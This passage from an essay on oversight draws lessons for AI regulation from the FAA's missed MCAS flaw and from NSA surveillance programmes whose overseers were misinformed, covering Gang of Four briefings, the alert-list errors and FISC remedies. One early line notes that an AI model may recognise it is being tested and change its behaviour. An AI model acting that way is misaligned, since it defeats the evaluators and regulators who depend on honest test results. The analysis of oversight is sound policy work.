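State AI laws are starting to turn some of these business risks into legal ones. California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. If staff told directors that the company had skipped a test the framework required, directors who ignored them would be in a weaker position than before the law. Shareholders would still find it much harder to challenge a disputed judgement that a model was safe enough.

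### Advantages that the FAA had

The FAA could have compared Boeing's simulator result with an agreed four-second assumption if it had received the result. AI regulators have few such standards, and an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

Aviation also has a long record of flights and accidents, so regulators can estimate how often a type of failure happens and learn from each crash. AI companies release new models every few months, and a model that causes no disaster in its first weeks may still be dangerous if someone later tries to misuse it.

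The FAA can also act quickly once a danger is obvious. It grounded the MAX fleet three days after the second crash, though other countries had done so first. In 2024 it grounded 171 aircraft within hours of the door-plug failure and then limited Boeing's production. No US agency has a similar established power over AI models. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

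The FAA missed the problem with MCAS despite these advantages, which is a reason to expect AI regulators to miss some problems too. But AI regulators have one advantage over the FAA, because an outside institute can run thousands of tests on a copy of a model without risking anyone's life, if it isolates the tests properly.

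## US surveillance programmes: overseers barred from consulting experts

The FAA's managers could consult specialists, even if they sometimes overruled them. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had no one to consult about a secret programme at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. He learned of the programme at a meeting with Vice President Dick Cheney on 17 July 2003. He wrote to Cheney the same day, by hand so that his own staff would not see classified information.

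Rockefeller wrote in his letter to Cheney, "I am neither a technician, nor an attorney" (quoted in Kalven, 2006, *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings*). Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He told Cheney he would keep a copy in a secure place, and released it in December 2005 (UPI, 2005).

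President George W. Bush had authorised the programme soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It let the NSA intercept calls and messages into and out of the United States if the agency had reason to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. A 1978 law normally required an order for this from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret. The programme bypassed the court, and the public learned of it only in December 2005, from the *New York Times*.

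### What a briefed senator could do

Rockefeller's briefing was a "Gang of Four" notification, named after the chair and the senior opposition member of each of the two congressional intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* describes such notifications as an informal custom with no basis in statute. A separate "Gang of Eight" procedure, which adds the party leaders in both chambers, has a legal basis but covers only covert action.

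Critics complained that members at such briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, a former chair of the House committee, said he could not bring a lawyer or subject experts. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate Democrats, had the same experience and told *Newsweek*, "You don't even know what questions to ask." Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee when the programme began, said nobody had told him that it would involve eavesdropping on American citizens.

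Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired Rockefeller's committee, said senators had significant tools for influencing the executive, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", according to The Washington Times (2005). Rockefeller could have complained to the president or tried to cut the programme's funding, but cutting the funding would have required votes from colleagues he could not tell about the programme.

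He may have had more freedom than he thought. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute stopped committee leaders from sharing what they heard with other members, and the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* calls the ban more a matter of convention than a binding rule. But a senator would have wanted legal advice before relying on that, and he could not get any.

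Cheney later dismissed the letter as an attempt by Rockefeller to cover himself. He said in an interview carried by The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* that "nobody objected" when officials explained the programme. Both accounts could be true if Rockefeller stayed quiet in the room and wrote afterwards. Even then, his silence would be poor evidence of approval, since he had said that he could not judge the programme.

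The argument for such tight secrecy is strongest when a leak could kill someone within days, as in the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. President Carter did not tell even the committees' leaders about the rescue in advance. The argument is weaker for a programme that runs for more than five years. By January 2007 the government had briefed 3,000 people on Bush's programme, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), a set of notes on a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general. Some of them were probably briefed after the press had exposed the programme. Still, giving each of the four legislators a lawyer and an engineer with clearances would have added only eight people.

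### Checks inside the government

A legislator who could not consult experts might reasonably assume that the government's lawyers had examined the programme properly. The inspectors general of five agencies later studied whether the lawyers had done so, and published their findings in the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows, usually has several lawyers review each opinion. But John Yoo was the only lawyer in the office with access to this programme from October 2001 until he left in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know that Yoo was working on it.

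Other lawyers gained access after Yoo left and found serious flaws in his work. He had described some of the activities inaccurately. He had also argued that Congress had not clearly meant to limit the president's surveillance powers in national security matters, without addressing a section of the 1978 law that allows warrantless surveillance for only 15 days after Congress declares war. Several senior Justice Department and FBI officials nearly resigned over the dispute in March 2004. The White House then agreed to modify the programme, within months of the new lawyers gaining access.

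The NSA held about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff by January 2007, 17 of them before the press reports. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director for most of that time, told the inspectors general that nobody at these briefings suggested stopping the programme.

The NSA's inspector general and general counsel also lacked information. Joel Brenner, who became inspector general in April 2002, learned of the programme four months later, as he recalls in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*. Two years after the programme began, neither he nor the general counsel had seen the full legal opinion justifying it, according to EFF, a digital rights group. When the general counsel asked to read it, Cheney's lawyer read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line, according to the blog emptywheel. The inspector general could check whether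 analysts followed the president's order but could not assess the legal argument for it.

### The alert list

In May 2006 the surveillance court began to supervise the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. These show which numbers called each other and when, but not what people said. Most belonged to people nobody was investigating. The court allowed the collection on condition that the NSA searched the records only by using numbers it had specific reasons to link to terrorism. The legal term for this test is "reasonable, articulable suspicion".

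The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts and automatically compared it with the new records every day. In August 2006 it told the court that every foreign number on the list had passed the test, and that every domestic number either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that had passed. It gave the court similar descriptions until December 2008.

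They were wrong. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March records that only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, about 11%, met the standard on 15 January 2009. The NSA had been making the prohibited comparisons daily since the court first authorised the collection.

Some NSA staff had apparently believed that the restriction applied only to "archived" data, meaning records already in certain databases, and not to newly arrived records. Judge Reggie Walton, who wrote the order, said this reading "strains credulity". The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The agency said this was because reviewers understood the draft's terms differently and "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system.

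Analysts misunderstood it as well. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the telephone records without realising it. They used 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard, even though the NSA had trained them in the court's rules.

### Deceived or misinformed?

If an official is lying to an overseer, at least one person knows the truth, and a subpoena for that person's emails, a colleague's testimony or the threat of prosecution might reveal it. These tools are much less useful when the official is sincere but mistaken. At a hearing in August 2006, a judge asked an NSA witness to affirm that the agency's first report was accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge. The witness did, but could have done so honestly even if the report was wrong.

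Judge Walton did not know at first whether officials had knowingly misdescribed the list to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In January 2009 the court ordered the government to name every official who had known that the list contained unchecked numbers, and to say when each had learned of it. Somebody did know, because the NSA's lawyers had approved procedures for using unchecked numbers. But the people who knew may not have realised that the government had described the list differently to the court, and the people who wrote that description may not have known about the practice.

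Walton called the misstatements material, but did not find in his March order that anyone had lied. Whether anyone had lied made no difference for his purposes, because the errors had kept both the court and the government from stopping daily violations for more than two years.

An overseer who might be misinformed needs evidence from the system itself as well as from the people who describe it. In this case, a simple count of the alert list against the record of approvals would have been enough. Anyone with access to both could have done it without understanding the whole system, but the court had to rely on the NSA. The 31 analysts' mistake was harder to find, because somebody had to work out which databases their software was searching.

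Secrecy probably makes honest mistakes like these more likely, because fewer people who know the system can read a draft and object to it. However, Walton did not blame secrecy, and Boeing's chief project engineer lacked basic facts about MCAS though Boeing had no such security rules.

### Three misdescriptions in less than three years

In May 2011 the government told the court about another mistake. The NSA's "upstream" collection intercepted some internet traffic as it crossed the network. The court had understood that the agency took individual messages to, from or about its targets, but the agency was taking whole "transactions", which could bundle a target's message with messages from people unconnected to the target.

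Judge John Bates complained in a footnote to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 that this was the "third instance in less than three years" of a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

| Programme | What the court understood | What the NSA was doing | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone records, from 2006 | Numbers on the alert list had passed the required check | About nine in ten had not | Justice Department lawyers asked about the list in January 2009 |
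| Internet metadata (records of who contacted whom), from 2004 | The NSA collected only the kinds of data the court had authorised | Virtually every record included some unauthorised data | An NSA review finished in August 2009 |
| Upstream collection, approved in 2008 | The NSA collected individual messages | It collected bundles that could include unrelated messages | A government letter in May 2011 |

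While Bates spent five months questioning the government about upstream collection, the NSA manually reviewed a representative sample of what it had collected. From this it estimated that it took in as many as 56,000 communications a year entirely between people in the United States, according to IAPP's *NSA Gathered E-mails Prior to FISA Court-Ordered Revision*.

The NSA was collecting over 250 million internet communications a year under the same law, about 9% of them upstream. The domestic communications made up roughly 1 in 400 of the upstream total. The sample gave Bates a measure of how many Americans the collection affected, which no official's description had done. He ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles broke both the surveillance law and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

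### The defenders' best point

The government reported the errors of 2009 and 2011 itself. According to the U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009), Justice Department lawyers attended an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009 at which the alert list came up, and emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]* records that the department notified the court on 15 January. An agency trying to deceive the court would be unlikely to have allowed disclosure so quickly.

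This is evidence of good faith, and it also suggests that review by cleared outsiders can work. The Justice Department's lawyers, who had clearances but did not work for the NSA, found the problem by asking what a familiar term meant, whereas Rockefeller could not have sent anyone to ask.

The point applies to some errors more than others. The government first reported problems with internet metadata in February 2009, after a court order to investigate, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Walton, J.) (May 2009)*. A court that learns of errors only when the agency reports them also cannot tell how many the agency has yet to find.

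### How well the repairs worked

Walton let the NSA keep collecting telephone records because the government insisted that they were vital, but the government now had to ask the court's permission for each search. It could search without permission only to protect someone's life from an imminent threat, and then it had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

He also wanted sworn evidence that any technical fix had been tested successfully. An earlier fix had not prevented further unchecked searches. After the 31 analysts' mistake, the NSA had changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access to the records deliberately, but one analyst never installed the change, and two others then searched with 280 more unchecked numbers.

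The order pressed the NSA to finish a full review of its systems. That review had already found, on 18 February, a second automated tool that broke the rules, and the similar review of internet metadata exposed years of overcollection. In September the government demonstrated the system to three of the court's judges, apparently at the NSA, according to emptywheel's *John Bates Intervened in the Phone Dragnet Problems*. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Walton found in November that the NSA's new reports were still not detailed enough.

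To fix upstream collection, the NSA agreed to separate the riskiest bundles and restrict access to them, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the new rules that autumn. The government had also promised that analysts would not search upstream data for named Americans. In 2017 the court revealed that analysts had run such searches far more often than it had been told. Its presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, criticised the NSA's "lack of candor" in not disclosing the problem sooner. The NSA's own inspector general had helped to uncover the searches, so the internal check had worked, but its findings had reached the court late.

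Access to an agency's files gives inspectors general a great advantage. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Judges had approved all four. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* explains that the agency applying for a wiretap holds the relevant facts, and a judge decides based on what the agency submits.

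But inspectors do not always check the numbers they receive. The NSA Office of the Inspector General began overseeing Bush's programme in August 2002 and had issued 12 reports by mid-2008. In a later review, it relied on the programme office's own figures for how many phone numbers and other identifiers the NSA had targeted. Inspectors can also struggle to get testimony. Yoo, former attorney general John Ashcroft and Cheney's lawyer were among those who declined or did not answer interview requests for the 2009 report.

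Until 2015, judges on the surveillance court usually heard only from the government. That year, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which gave the court independent advisers with security clearances. The court must keep a list of at least five and appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate. It can also appoint one for technical help.

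The advisers have changed at least one important outcome. In 2018 they challenged the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed with part of their argument, and an appeals court ruled in 2019 that the FBI had to keep better records of such searches. The advisers could read the rules in that dispute, but they would find it harder to catch an error like the alert list, because they would start from the same inaccurate description as the judge.

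The 2015 law also ended the bulk collection of telephone records, so the NSA had to request specific records from phone companies. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained since 2015, because its analysts had noticed that companies had sent some records the agency had no right to receive. It later shut the programme down.

In 2009 the government supported its claim that the telephone records were vital by citing 275 reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations. Judge Walton was not impressed by the opening of an investigation alone, but he deferred to the government's judgement. After Edward Snowden's leaks made the programme public, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government body whose members can read classified material, examined the evidence. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving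 a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members concluded that the programme was unlawful and should end.

The board has access by law, so an agency cannot simply decline to invite it back, as an AI company can with an outside assessor. But the president can leave its seats empty or try to remove its members. The board had no full-time chair until 2013. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, leaving the board without a quorum.
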